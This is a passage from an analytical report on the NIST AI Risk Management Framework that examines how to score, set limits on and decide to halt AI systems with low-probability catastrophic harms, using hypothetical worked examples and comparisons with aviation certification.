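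NIST is less clear about how teams should use the estimates than about how to make them. In its introduction to the MAP 5.1 entry, NIST says that teams may consider the likelihood estimates when deciding whether to deploy, and can use both likelihood and magnitude to allocate testing resources if they go ahead. Read literally, this would let an organisation approve a system because a disaster is improbable and only then look at how bad it would be. NIST probably did not intend this, because the MAP 5.1 outcome covers both likelihood and magnitude.

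### When nobody knows the probability

In section 1.2.1 of the framework, NIST cautions that the lack of a measurement does not show whether a risk is high or low. A lack of evidence that a model could cause a disaster therefore does not show that the risk is low, because the event may be rare or nobody may have looked for evidence. Similarly, being unable to show that a model is safe does not mean that the risk is high.

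NIST gives several reasons why risk is difficult to measure, and at least three of them apply to extreme harm: laboratory results may differ from real-world results, a risk may be hidden early in a system's life and grow as the system changes, and experts have no agreed and reliable metrics for risk. A model that fails to disrupt a simulated grid in testing could therefore still do so later with better tools. Success in the simulation also might not carry over to real equipment and the engineers who run it.

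An assessor still has to enter a likelihood in the formula. A range is more honest than a single rank, with a note of the evidence for each end. Leaving the risk out treats it as zero. Giving it the lowest likelihood rank because the event has never happened treats ignorance as a sign of low risk, which NIST rules out. The middle rank looks neutral but has no evidence behind it either. The MAP 5.1 and GOVERN 1.3 entries neither suggest a range nor rule one out.

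The magnitude of a harm is often easier to estimate than its probability. Engineers know roughly how many people depend on a regional grid and how long hospitals can run on generators. A team that cannot estimate how likely a blackout is can still record how many people it could kill, and that figure is no less informative without a probability.

### Model A and system B

Two hypothetical systems show how much the choice of method can matter. Model A is a general-purpose model that could enable a long regional power failure. Its developer's best estimate is a 1 in 10,000 chance of this happening each year, with a plausible range of 1 in a million to 1 in 100. The failure would kill 100,000 people. System B controls heavy machinery and has a 50% chance each year of an accident that kills four people.

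In expected deaths per year, they compare as follows:

- Model A: 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10, with a range of 0.1 to 1,000.
- System B: 0.5 × 4 = 2.

On the best estimate, A is five times worse than B, but the range for A runs from twenty times better to five hundred times worse. The two are equal when A's probability is 1 in 50,000, so to rank them the assessor only has to judge whether the true probability is above or below that figure.

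The best estimate is also a poor summary of an uncertain probability. Suppose the developer considers three values equally plausible: 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Their average is about 1 in 300, which gives around 340 expected deaths per year, nearly all of them from the highest value. An assessor who records only the middle value would expect 10 deaths per year and miss most of the risk.

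Many organisations would use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood rating and an impact rating into a single level. If both ratings run from 1 to 5, Model A gets the lowest likelihood and the highest impact, for a score of 1 × 5 = 5. System B is likely to cause harm but would kill few people compared with A, so it gets 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, for a score of 4 × 2 = 8. This reverses the order, putting B first.

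This happens because the ranks compress large differences into small ones. A's disaster would kill 25,000 times as many people as B's accident, but A's impact score is only 2.5 times as high. B's accident is 5,000 times as likely as A's disaster, and its likelihood score is four times as high. The ranks therefore shrink the difference in deaths more than the difference in likelihood. Adding the ranks instead of multiplying them gives 6 for each system, which still doesn't place A above B.

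Ranking by expected deaths can understate a harm that has been divided into several scenarios. If A's developer listed ten routes to the blackout, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, each route would have one expected death per year and would rank below system B. MAP 5.1 covers the rating of "each identified impact", so the ranking can depend on how finely a team divides its impacts. Someone has to add the routes together before comparing the blackout with other harms.

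Barrett and colleagues note that an event's probability can be low in the short term but significant over a longer period. If model A stayed in use for 20 years, the chance of the blackout would be about 0.2 per cent on the best estimate and about 18 per cent at the top of the range.

### The same systems on NIST's security scales

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, September 2012) contains sample scales for likelihood, impact and risk that organisations can adapt. It predates the AI framework by more than a decade and deals with threats to computer systems, but Barrett and colleagues based their impact scale on it, and a security team assessing an AI system may well have it already.

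The impact scale has five levels. A "high" event has a severe or catastrophic effect on an organisation, individuals or the nation, and loss of life is one example. A "very high" event has multiple such effects. Model A's blackout is clearly a "very high" event. System B's accident is a "high" event, although its four deaths could count as multiple severe effects.

For accidents and errors, the likelihood scale includes frequencies. "Very low" covers anything that happens less than once every ten years, and "low" covers events that happen less than once a year but more than once in ten. On these figures A's likelihood is very low, and B's, at once every two years on average, is low. The following grid combines likelihood and impact:

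| Impact of the event | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Moderate likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high impact | Low | Moderate | High | Very high | Very high |
| High impact | Low | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate impact | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low impact | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Very low impact | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

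Model A and system B are both rated low. NIST defines a low risk as an event with a "limited adverse effect", so anyone who reads only the final level and its description would conclude that A threatens minor damage, not 100,000 deaths.

The whole plausible range of A's probability, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, also fits inside "very low", so the assessor doesn't have to argue about the estimate. But the rating would be the same even for a blackout that happened every eleven years, which would mean about 9,000 expected deaths per year.

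Small differences in how an assessor reads the scales can also change B's rating. The likelihood scale is half verbal, and "somewhat likely", which belongs to the moderate level, seems a fair description of an even chance. On that reading, B's risk is moderate and outranks A's. The same happens if four deaths count as multiple severe effects.

The grid gives a different answer if the assessor builds up the likelihood in stages. The FAIR Institute, an industry body that promotes its own way of quantifying risk, explains the stages in *Fixing NIST 800-30* with an attack that floods a website with traffic. The assessor estimates how likely the attack is, then how likely it is to bring the site down, and combines the two into an overall likelihood using a separate NIST table. If an event is very unlikely but almost certain to do harm once it happens, the table rates its overall likelihood as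 low, one level above the likelihood of the event itself. That cannot be right, because an event and its consequence together can never be more likely than the event alone. The extra step raises system A's overall likelihood to low and system B's to moderate, and both risks become moderate.

NIST also provides numbers for the levels, in one version 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10, and lets organisations decide how to combine them. If a company applied the Playbook's formula to these numbers, model A would score 0 × 10 = 0, because "very low" likelihood has the value zero, and it would score zero however large the impact. System B would score 2 × 8 = 16.

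| Method | Model A | System B | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year, best estimate | 10 | 2 | A |
| Ranks from 1 to 5, multiplied | 5 | 8 | B |
| Ranks from 1 to 5, added | 6 | 6 | Equal |
| SP 800-30 grid, likelihood rated directly | Low | Low | Equal |
| SP 800-30 grid, likelihood built in stages | Moderate | Moderate | Equal |
| SP 800-30 numbers, multiplied | 0 | 16 | B |

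Some extreme risks would never reach the grid. An organisation using the guide can set levels of likelihood that need no further consideration. Before analysing a threat, it also rates the threat's relevance, on a scale from threats it has seen itself down to those that a "somewhat credible" source has described. NIST notes that more risk-tolerant organisations are likely to want substantive evidence before taking a threat seriously. Such evidence would be hard to find for a harm that has never occurred.

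NIST intended these scales as a starting point. It tells organisations to tailor them and add examples relevant to their own work, so a company could change the cell for very low likelihood and very high impact. NIST also suggests further questions for risks that share a level, including how large the immediate and future impacts would be, and how much one risk would set off others. Asking those questions about two "low" risks would show that A's is the larger disaster. But this extra step only sorts risks within a level, so it would not lift A above a moderate risk of some other kind.

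### Barrett and colleagues' impact scale

Barrett and colleagues replaced "the Nation" in NIST's impact scale with "the Nation or society as a whole", which suits harms that cross borders, and added their catastrophic-risk factors to the description of the high level. An assessor can therefore rate a general-purpose model's potential impact as high because of the kind of system it is, even if nobody has worked out exactly how a disaster would happen.

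The scale makes it much less likely that a team will rate an extreme harm as minor for lack of a scenario, but it doesn't change how impact is combined with likelihood. In NIST's grid, a harm with very low likelihood is low risk whether its impact is high or very high, so a team could use the improved scale correctly and still get the same result for model A. The researchers also accept quantitative estimates of impact, with thresholds for each category, in place of the written levels. A category that starts at 10,000 deaths, for example, would at least separate A from B on impact.

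### Criticism and defence of risk matrices

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox, a risk analyst, argued from their mathematical properties that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, as the SP 800-30 grid does here, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, as the multiplied ranks do. Cox also found that matrices do worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe events are rarer. They can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

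Likelihood and severity are usually negatively correlated for extreme harms. Frequent catastrophes would already have prompted some response, so those that remain a concern tend to be rare or unprecedented. An organisation with a few AI systems like model A and many like system B therefore has the mix of risks for which Cox's warning is most serious.

The usual defence of qualitative scales is that numbers can mislead too. The figure of ten expected deaths per year for model A looks exact, but the evidence is also consistent with a figure a hundred times larger or smaller. A manager who sees "10" may trust it more than one who sees "low", without having better reason to. NIST acknowledges in its security guide that its likelihood rating is a score based on evidence, experience and expert judgment, not a probability in the statistical sense. It also cautions that risk ratings may be very coarse,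 and that the level chosen for a borderline risk can significantly affect priorities.

People without statistical training can also discuss ratings expressed in words, a small organisation can apply them in an afternoon, and an auditor can check whether a team followed its own definitions. Barrett and colleagues similarly aim to provide steps that an organisation can document and others can verify, even where nobody can yet measure the probability or the consequences.

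These are good reasons for using written levels to record a judgment, but they do not justify multiplying the levels or using a grid to set priorities. In the example, one rough number, A's break-even probability of 1 in 50,000, is enough to show what the ranking depends on, and an assessor can calculate it without claiming to know A's true probability. If the inputs are too vague even for that, the evidence is inadequate, and putting it in a grid will not improve it.

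MAP 5.1 calls only for the organisation to identify and document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. Multiplying the two into a combined score comes from the voluntary Playbook entry for GOVERN 1.3. A developer can meet MAP 5.1 for model A by separately recording the magnitude (up to 100,000 deaths) and the likelihood (between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 per year), with the evidence for each figure and a note that the upper end of the probability range accounts for nearly all of the expected harm. That record is more useful than the word "low" to someone deciding whether to proceed.

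## Setting the limit of acceptable risk

To decide whether a company should release model A, somebody has to compare the number of people a blackout could kill, and the rough likelihood of that blackout, with a limit on acceptable risk. NIST does not supply that limit, and states in section 1.2.2 of the framework (1.1.2 in the web copy) that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". The rest of its advice on limits is in that section and in subcategories GOVERN 1.3 and MAP 1.5, with their Playbook entries. All of these belong to version 1.0, and no revision had replaced them by early December 2026.

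### What section 1.2.2 leaves open

NIST defers first to any limits that laws, regulators, sector bodies or professions have already set. Banks have some guidance of this kind from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. Its framework for examiners sets out illustrative risk tiers for banks' use of AI in work such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection (OCC, 2026). A laboratory that sells one general-purpose model to banks, hospitals and software companies will find much less to adopt because it belongs to no single sector. NIST says only that organisations without guidelines should define a "reasonable" tolerance.

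The framework does not explain what would make a risk tolerance unreasonable, and it expects tolerances to vary with organisations' priorities and resources. A small shop may sensibly accept pricing errors that a large retailer would pay to prevent. But this variation makes little sense for a blackout, because the number of deaths does not depend on the developer's testing budget.

NIST also concedes that methods for weighing harms against costs and benefits are still developing and that, while the difficulty of specifying tolerances remains unresolved, there may be contexts where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable". Extreme harm looks like one of those contexts, but NIST gives no advice on what to do in them. The text of section 1.2.2 would allow a cautious developer to conclude that it should not proceed without a framework that works, but it would also allow a hurried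 one to conclude that the framework does not apply to its product and carry on without it.

The concession is about choosing a limit, not about finding out whether a system meets it. A company can decide, before testing anything, that it will not accept more than a 1 in a million chance per year of causing mass deaths. For extreme harm, that decision is usually the easier part, and the company may have no way to show whether its model is within the limit.

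### Who should choose the limit

There is a good case for not setting a numerical limit, because NIST wrote the framework for "organizations of all sizes and in all sectors" and any single limit would be wrong for most of them. Software that reads chest scans will miss some tumours, and some of those patients will die. If it misses fewer than radiologists would without it, a limit on deaths that ruled it out would lead to more deaths. A music app, by contrast, should not cause any deaths. NIST warns in section 1.2.3 that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because organisations cannot prevent every failure and may waste scarce resources trying.

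NIST is also a standards agency, and deciding how much danger the public must accept is a job for legislatures and regulators, to whom section 1.2.2 defers. A numerical limit published in 2023 might even have done harm if companies had treated it as official permission to impose risks up to that level.

The case against setting the limit by an organisation's readiness to bear risk is that this makes sense only when the organisation bears the risk it chooses. With model A, other people bear nearly all of it.

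Suppose that model A's developer is worth $10 billion and that a public authority values each life at $10 million. The 100,000 deaths would then amount to a loss of $1 trillion, but the developer cannot lose more than $10 billion. At the best estimate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected loss is $1 million a year for the developer and $100 million a year for the public. If the model earns a profit of $50 million a year, releasing it looks like an easy decision to the company, even if nobody there is reckless or dishonest. Counting everyone, it is a bad decision unless customers gain at least $50 million a year more than they pay.

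NIST refers to the level of risk acceptable "to organizations or society" but describes a procedure only for organisations. Its newer guidance on technology risk also focuses on the organisation. According to NIST's bulletin *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (22 October 2026), a draft publication covering AI and other technologies would help organisations express risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can compare them with other business risks. The blackout, if expressed only in those terms, would appear as one company's loss.

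The argument for flexibility justifies omitting a universal number, but it doesn't justify leaving unclear whose losses count. NIST could have advised organisations to set a separate limit for harm to people outside the organisation, stated in terms of what would happen to those people, and still let each organisation choose the figure.

### The Playbook's tools for fixing a maximum

Under MAP 1.5, an organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances. Under GOVERN 1.3, it has processes for deciding how much risk management work to do based on those tolerances. Neither outcome limits how high the tolerances can be, so a company that documents a very high tolerance meets MAP 1.5 as fully as one that documents a low one.

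In the Playbook entry for GOVERN 1.3, NIST describes tolerances as ranging from "negligible", meaning almost no risk, to "critical", which covers risks that can result in "irredeemable" losses. The wording is confusing because "critical" describes a risk an organisation faces, not how much risk it tolerates. Read literally, the wording implies that a company with a critical tolerance would accept irredeemable losses. NIST describes only the two ends of the scale and does not mark any level as unacceptable.

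The definition of "critical" has one advantage for extreme harm because it depends on what a risk can result in, not on how likely the result is. Model A is therefore critical at any probability. But the same paragraph of the Playbook contains the formula that multiplies impact by likelihood, and some of the scoring methods applied earlier rate model A as low, so a team could reach either rating. A team that wants the rating to reflect the size of the harm should assign the critical level by description and use the score only to compare risks within a level.

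The closest NIST comes to setting a limit is in its suggested actions for MAP 1.5, which include identifying a "maximum allowable risk tolerance" above which the organisation will not deploy the system, or will have to decommission it early. This is clear, and it links a risk rating to a decision. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Fergusson, 2023), a guide for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, treats it as one of the most notable recommendations in the MAP function. The guide's summary also shows that the recommendation is weak because the organisation sets its own maximum.

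NIST ties the maximum to a "contextual or application setting", which is a problem for a general-purpose model. If 50 companies each build a product on model A, and each product has a 1 in a million chance per year of contributing to a separate disaster, every product could meet a limit of 1 in a million, but the total chance of a disaster would be about 1 in 20,000 per year. The developer needs a limit for the whole model, which it can divide among the products.

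NIST does not specify what a maximum should contain. For extreme harm, a usable one would need at least the following:

- The harm, described by its effect on the people who would suffer it, such as the number of deaths among the public.
- A probability and the period it covers.
- A rule for adding together all the routes to the harm and all the products built on the model.
- A statement of which estimate has to meet the limit: the best guess, the average or the upper end of the range.
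- The name of whoever may change the limit, and a record of earlier versions.

NIST suggests that policies acknowledge that risk tolerance may change over a system's life. New law or better knowledge of the harm can be good reasons to change it, but a company could also raise its limit after learning that a nearly finished product exceeds it. Under MAP 1.5, NIST suggests that organisations document how they identified their maximum risk tolerance and what criteria and assumptions they used. Doing this before testing would at least make a later change visible.

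### Keeping the decision independent

NIST says under MAP 1.5 that go/no-go decisions can take account of stakeholder feedback but "remain independent" of stakeholders' vested financial or reputational interests. This is valuable advice for extreme harm, because people inside and outside the developer see model A so differently. However, the organisation making the decision also has a financial interest in the outcome, and NIST does not say who within the organisation could be independent. The impact assessment team NIST suggests under MAP 5.2 should be separate from the developers, but it would rate the harm and would not decide on release.

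The MAP 1.3 entry makes this harder to apply. NIST writes there that a clearly defined business purpose makes go/no-go decisions clearer, and that organisations can feel confident in avoiding a risk that outweighs the system's advantages. An executive who follows both entries has to weigh the commercial benefit while staying independent of it. One possible solution is for people whose pay does not depend on the release to apply the limit first, and for managers to then weigh the commercial benefits only of systems that pass.

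### Refusing a system that nobody can map

The MAP 1.5 entry also contains the Playbook's most direct remark on risks that nobody can estimate. NIST writes there that when mapping is "prohibitively difficult", a no-go decision "may be considered" for that system. An organisation can therefore refuse a system because it does not understand the danger well enough, without first having to show that the danger is large. An employee who has been told that there is no evidence of a problem can cite this remark as a reason to stop, which the framework's caution about unmeasured risks does not provide.

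The Playbook's wording does not support a much stronger reading, because the Playbook is voluntary and "may be considered" would be mild even in a binding rule. NIST does not define "prohibitively difficult", which could mean impossible or merely too expensive for the organisation. If it means too expensive, a rich laboratory and a poor one could reach different decisions about the same model.

It is also unclear whether the remark covers model A. Its developer has identified the harm and knows roughly how many people would die, but can only place the probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. Someone who wants to release the model can say that the team has mapped the risk and found it uncertain. An opponent can answer that likelihood is part of MAP 5.1, so a team that cannot estimate it has not finished mapping. The second argument is better, because such a wide range leaves open whether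 the model is tolerable at all, but the text does not force anyone to accept that argument.

If the remark were applied strictly to every uncertain risk, it would rule out nearly all general-purpose models, because someone can describe an extreme harm of unknown probability for almost any of them. NIST probably did not mean this. Under MAP 3.3, it recommends a narrower scope for large language models because they are difficult to map.

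An organisation could apply the remark in practice by adding conditions. It might refuse a system when the possible harm exceeds a stated number of deaths, the upper end of the probability range is above the organisation's limit, and narrowing the system's use would not bring it below that limit. Under these conditions, it would refuse model A but not the music app. It would sometimes refuse a safe system, and the public would lose any benefits from that system in the meantime. The organisation could reverse that mistake when better evidence arrived, but it could not undo 100,000 deaths from a blackout.

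The remark is also easy to miss because it appears in the entry's explanatory text, as does the sentence on independence, and none of the six suggested actions repeats either. A team that turns those actions into a checklist, as Fergusson does, will include the maximum tolerance but leave out the other two points.

### How civil aviation sets its limits

In section 3.2 of the framework, NIST advises those managing AI safety risks to take cues from fields such as transportation. It doesn't say which cues, but civil aviation has an explicit method for limiting improbable disasters. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the designs of large passenger aircraft. Its guidance on aircraft systems, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), contains a scale on which the permitted probability of a failure falls as its effects become worse:

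| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Term for the permitted probability | Highest permitted probability per flight hour, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
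| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

A design exceeds the limit if a catastrophic failure is more likely than about 1 in a billion. A low risk rating elsewhere cannot offset this, as it could in a risk matrix that produces a single score.

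The figure of 1 in a billion dates from the 1960s, when British officials working on the certification of Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents, which gave a target of 1 in 10 million for all catastrophic system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided the target equally among them, which gave a limit of 1 in a billion for each.

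The officials started from the total and divided it, as a developer with many products built on one model would have to do. They also had a known accident rate to start from, which an AI developer worried about an unprecedented disaster does not have. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because experience in service has shown that the resulting level of safety is acceptable. AI developers have no comparable record for checking a limit on extreme harm.

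The unit of a risk limit matters as much as the number. If 1,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 3 million hours annually, so a failure with a probability of exactly 1 in a billion per flight hour would occur about once in 330 years. If a developer applied the same figure to each query, a model that answered a billion queries a day would be allowed an average of one disaster a day. A yearly limit for the whole model avoids this.

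The FAA does not accept a calculated probability below 1 in a billion as sufficient if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur. Designers must also assume that any single component can fail, however unlikely that is, and show that no such failure would be catastrophic. When the probability is impossible to determine, as with the many circumstances that can lead to an emergency evacuation, the FAA exempts the equipment from this analysis and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An AI developer that cannot estimate how often someone will try to attack a grid could similarly set conditions that the model must meet before release, such as that the failure of one safeguard must never be enough to give an attacker effective help.

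Aviation is an imperfect model in other ways. Its highest category begins at two deaths, so it groups the loss of a small airliner with that of a large one and would need further levels to separate either from a regional disaster. Its probabilities mostly describe equipment failures, whereas an attacker can look for the weakest safeguard and try again.

The largest difference is that a manufacturer has to convince the FAA that its design is safe enough, while a developer using the AI RMF chooses its own limit and judges whether it has met it. The FAA's guidance is only one acceptable way of showing compliance, but the underlying requirement, amended in FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), is binding regulation that rests on a statutory duty to promote safe flight.

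### Model A against a limit of 1 in a million

Suppose that model A's developer adopts a severity-based rule that caps the probability of any event that could kill 100,000 people at 1 in a million per year, a figure used here only for illustration. That cap allows 0.1 expected deaths per year. For system B's accident, which kills four people, the same expected toll gives a cap of 1 in 40 per year. The accident has an even chance of happening each year, which is 20 times that cap. The risk matrices led to an argument about which system to deal with first, but both fail under this rule.

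For model A, the size of the excess depends on which estimate the developer uses:

| Estimate of model A's annual probability | Value | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 1 in a million | Just meets it |
| Best estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times too high |
| Average, if the low, best and high values are equally plausible | About 1 in 300 | About 3,400 times too high |
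| High end of the range | 1 in 100 | 10,000 times too high |

The developer can claim to meet the limit only by using the most favourable value it considers plausible. That would not be enough in aviation, where the FAA expects an applicant to make a "sufficiently conservative showing" and give reasons for its assumptions and data. The developer could not show that it meets the limit through accumulated experience either, because it would need about 3 million system-years without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the annual chance is below 1 in a million.

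It could try to reduce the probability instead. Two safeguards that each stop 90 per cent of attempts would cut the best estimate by a factor of 100, to the limit of 1 in a million, if they fail independently. The FAA cautions that such independence may not exist in practice and calls for specific studies of it. If the second safeguard stops only half of the attempts that get past the first, perhaps because the same trick defeats both, the probability is 1 in 200,000, which is five times the limit. At the high end of the range, even two independent safeguards would leave the model at 100 times the limit.

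The limit gives a usable answer here even though the estimate is vague, because almost the whole range lies above it. A looser limit of 1 in 1,000 would be harder to apply. The best estimate is a tenth of that limit, but the average is more than three times the limit, so the decision would depend on which of the two the developer had agreed to use.

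## Deciding whether development should stop

A developer that finds its model over the limit can add safeguards, delay the release or stop work on the model. The framework directly advises stopping only once, in a single sentence of section 1.2.3, within a paragraph about setting priorities. Subcategory MANAGE 1.1 of the Core covers the same decision but does not repeat the advice. Both passages are from version 1.0, and no revision of either had appeared by early December 2026.

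### The wording of the stopping provision

If an AI system presents unacceptable risk, NIST advises organisations in this provision to safely stop developing and deploying it until they can manage the risk. Each part of this advice requires interpretation.

NIST says development should stop where "an AI system presents unacceptable negative risk levels". It includes the word "negative" because its definition of risk covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. It doesn't say who decides whether a risk is "unacceptable", although the sentence before refers to risks "which the organization determines to be highest".

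"Highest" and "unacceptable" are also different tests, so ranking risks against each other cannot show when to stop. Every organisation has a highest risk, but that risk may be minor. A music app's highest risk might be that it recommends the same song too often, and nobody expects its makers to stop work over that. A laboratory, on the other hand, might have several risks that are all unacceptable.

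NIST then gives three examples of unacceptable risk:

| Example in the provision | Size of the harm | How close the harm has to be |
|---|---|---|
| "significant negative impacts are imminent" | Significant | About to happen |
| "severe harms are actually occurring" | Severe | Happening now |
| "catastrophic risks are present" | Catastrophic | Possible, with no harm or warning yet |

Of the framework's three examples, only catastrophic risk is enough by itself to stop development, while the other two require harm that has begun or is about to begin. This makes sense because a company can correct a chatbot's bad advice after the first complaints, but a developer that waits until a regional blackout is imminent has probably waited too long.

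The most important distinction in the provision is between "severe" and "catastrophic". A system that might one day cause severe harm fits none of the examples of unacceptable risk while the harm is neither occurring nor imminent, so its developer can continue unless the possible harm is classed as catastrophic, in which case the developer should stop. NIST does not say where the boundary between the two lies. The words "such as" leave the list of examples open, so a risk of severe harm could also count as unacceptable, but someone would have to argue for it.

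The word "should" makes the stopping provision a recommendation, like everything else in this voluntary document, but its wording is firmer than that of related passages. In the framework's next paragraph, NIST writes that certain systems "may call for" lower priority, and in the Playbook that a no-go decision "may be considered" when a risk is too difficult to map.

The framework's advice to stop covers development as well as deployment. The Playbook's maximum risk tolerance under MAP 1.5 is narrower, because NIST ties it only to deployment and early retirement. A company could comply with that limit while training a model it did not intend to release. The limit would therefore miss extreme harm that can begin before release, for example if someone steals an unfinished model.

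The sensible reading of "development" here is training to make the model more capable. That training should stop, while testing and work on safeguards continue, because the developer has to work on the system to bring the risk under control. In practice, capability training and safety work can be hard to separate. Teaching a model to refuse requests for help with an attack involves further training, and finding out what the model can do often means trying hard to get the best performance out of it.

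Another problem is the word "and", because the provision, read literally, would stop System B's engineers from redesigning the controller as well as stopping sales. The accidents happen on customers' sites, and the engineers could do the redesign in a workshop without endangering anyone. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) instead uses "development or deployment" in MANAGE 1.1, which lets an organisation decide about each separately.

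The provision applies to one AI system at a time, so a developer that abandoned one model and trained a larger successor by the same methods would have to apply the test again. A developer also has limited power over copies it has already given away. If it has published a model for anyone to download, it can stop its own service but not services run by others.

### Stopping safely, and for how long

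Development and deployment should cease "in a safe manner" because an abrupt halt can itself cause harm. Suppose one of the 50 companies that build on model A uses it to plan hospital beds. If the developer switched the model off overnight, patients could suffer. GOVERN 1.7 covers procedures for retiring systems without increasing risks. In the Playbook entry for MANAGE 2.4, NIST suggests planning backup systems, working out the effects upstream and downstream, and preserving material for forensic and legal review.

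A company that wanted to keep selling could use this advice to justify months of delay. NIST gives no time limit, but a rough one is easy to calculate for model A. On the best estimate of its risk, ten expected deaths a year, a five-week phase-out would mean about one expected death, so it is justified if switching the model off at once would probably kill more than one person. On the average estimate of around 340 deaths a year, the same five weeks would mean more than 30 expected deaths, and a slow phase-out is much harder to justify.

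The halt lasts "until risks can be sufficiently managed", so it is permanent if the developer never finds a way to manage them. The word "can" is loose, since a company may be able to manage a risk without yet doing so, and "sufficiently" again leaves open who decides what is acceptable. Under MANAGE 2.4, NIST suggests setting criteria for returning updated components to service and retiring those that cannot meet them, but it does not suggest writing the criteria before the halt. A company that writes them during the halt, while it is losing money every week, may well choose criteria it already meets.

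### Three readings

The provision can support different decisions about the same system, depending on how much weight a reader gives to the example about catastrophic risk.

On what might be called the absolute reading, catastrophic risk is unacceptable whatever an organisation is willing to tolerate. The grammar favours this reading. "Such as" introduces examples of the thing just named, so an organisation that accepts a catastrophic risk has accepted something NIST lists as unacceptable. The provision also doesn't mention tolerance, although the whole of the previous section is about it. The example of severe harms "actually occurring" supports this reading too, as it would be odd if a company could continue development while its product hurt people because its own policy allowed it.

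NIST declines to prescribe a risk tolerance in section 1.2.2, but a flat rule against catastrophic risk seems to prescribe one. The rule would also stop a great deal of useful work if even a slight chance of catastrophe counted.

On the tolerance reading, a catastrophic risk is unacceptable only if it exceeds the limit the organisation has set for itself. In section 1.2.2, NIST describes the level of risk that is "acceptable to organizations or society", and "unacceptable" a few paragraphs later naturally means the opposite. Most of the Playbook fits this reading. Under MANAGE 2.3, for example, NIST suggests decommissioning systems that "exceed risk tolerances", and it repeats the suggestion for systems from outside suppliers and for monitoring after release. In summarising the MAP guidance, Fergusson also mentions stopping deployment but not development.

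If the organisation's own risk tolerance decides every case, the three examples are redundant, because NIST could have written only that work should stop when risk exceeds tolerance. On this reading, a company that had set no limit for harm to outsiders would never have a reason to stop because of such harm. The phrase "or society" also counts against this reading, because it suggests that the organisation is not the only judge.

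If the provision is read as an illustration, it has no force and only presents a halt as the most extreme response to risk. The paragraph containing it begins with the highest risks, which call for the most thorough treatment, and ends with low-risk uses, which may need less. No subcategory repeats the provision, and no Playbook entry explains it. NIST also lets users choose among the Core's categories and subcategories, so an organisation could adopt the parts it wanted without considering a halt.

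The weakest reading is that the sentence merely illustrates a scale. If it did, NIST would not need to describe how to stop and when to restart. The examples illustrate the condition for stopping, but the rest of the sentence is advice. That advice is voluntary, like the rest of the framework, but it is still a recommendation.

The absolute reading can be reconciled with section 1.2.2, where NIST uses the word "reasonable" for the tolerances that organisations set themselves. The word must exclude some tolerances, and the examples in the next section are the best evidence of which ones. On this view, an organisation may choose its own figure, but a tolerance that permits catastrophic risk is not reasonable. This is an inference, because NIST nowhere connects the two passages, and a company could object that an upper bound on tolerance is still a prescription. However, this interpretation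 gives meaning to both passages, unlike the tolerance reading and the illustration reading.

### MANAGE 1.1 and the Core's other decision points

Under the MANAGE 1.1 outcome, an organisation judges whether the system does the job its makers set for it, and then whether to go ahead with developing or deploying it. NIST gives no grounds here for answering no. A team that reviews a system achieves the outcome whether it votes to continue or to stop.

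The first half of the outcome, whether a system achieves its stated objectives, is a poor guide to extreme harm. Model A may achieve its objectives very well, since it writes good software and answers questions accurately, but the danger comes from those same abilities.

In the Playbook entry, NIST describes formally weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits as standard practice. The five suggested actions are to consider the trustworthiness characteristics, use test results, track risks and benefits over the system's life, document performance and trade-offs, and evaluate those trade-offs in real use. None of them sets a level of risk that benefits cannot outweigh. The three questions NIST suggests documenting are about goals, objectives and requirements, with a passing reference to "ethical and compliance considerations". NIST lists *When not to design, build, or deploy*,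 a short work by Solon Barocas and colleagues, among the references but does not summarise it.

Weighing risks against benefits works well for software that reads chest scans, because the patients who bear the risk also receive the benefit. With model A, the people who bear the risk are mostly not the ones who benefit, and without a limit on the weighing, a large enough profit could outweigh any number of deaths. The provision for stopping development does not involve weighing risks against benefits, and NIST does not say which approach takes precedence.

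Other parts of the framework and Playbook also bear on whether to continue:

| Place | What the organisation does | Ground for stopping | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1.2.3 | Ceases work on a system | Unacceptable risk, with catastrophic risk as an example | Development and deployment |
| End of the MAP function | Makes an initial go/no-go decision | None given | Design, development or deployment |
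| MAP 1.5, Playbook | Refuses or retires a system | Risk above the organisation's maximum | Deployment |
| MEASURE 2.6 | Shows that a system is safe | Implied: no proof of safety, or residual risk above tolerance | Systems to be deployed |
| MANAGE 1.1 | Decides whether to proceed | None given | Development or deployment |
| MANAGE 1.3 | Chooses a response to a high-priority risk | None given, and accepting the risk is an option | Any stage |
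| MANAGE 2.3, Playbook | Decommissions a system | Risk above tolerance | Mostly systems in use |
| MANAGE 2.4, Playbook | Bypasses or deactivates a system | Five circumstances, including risk above tolerance | Systems in use |

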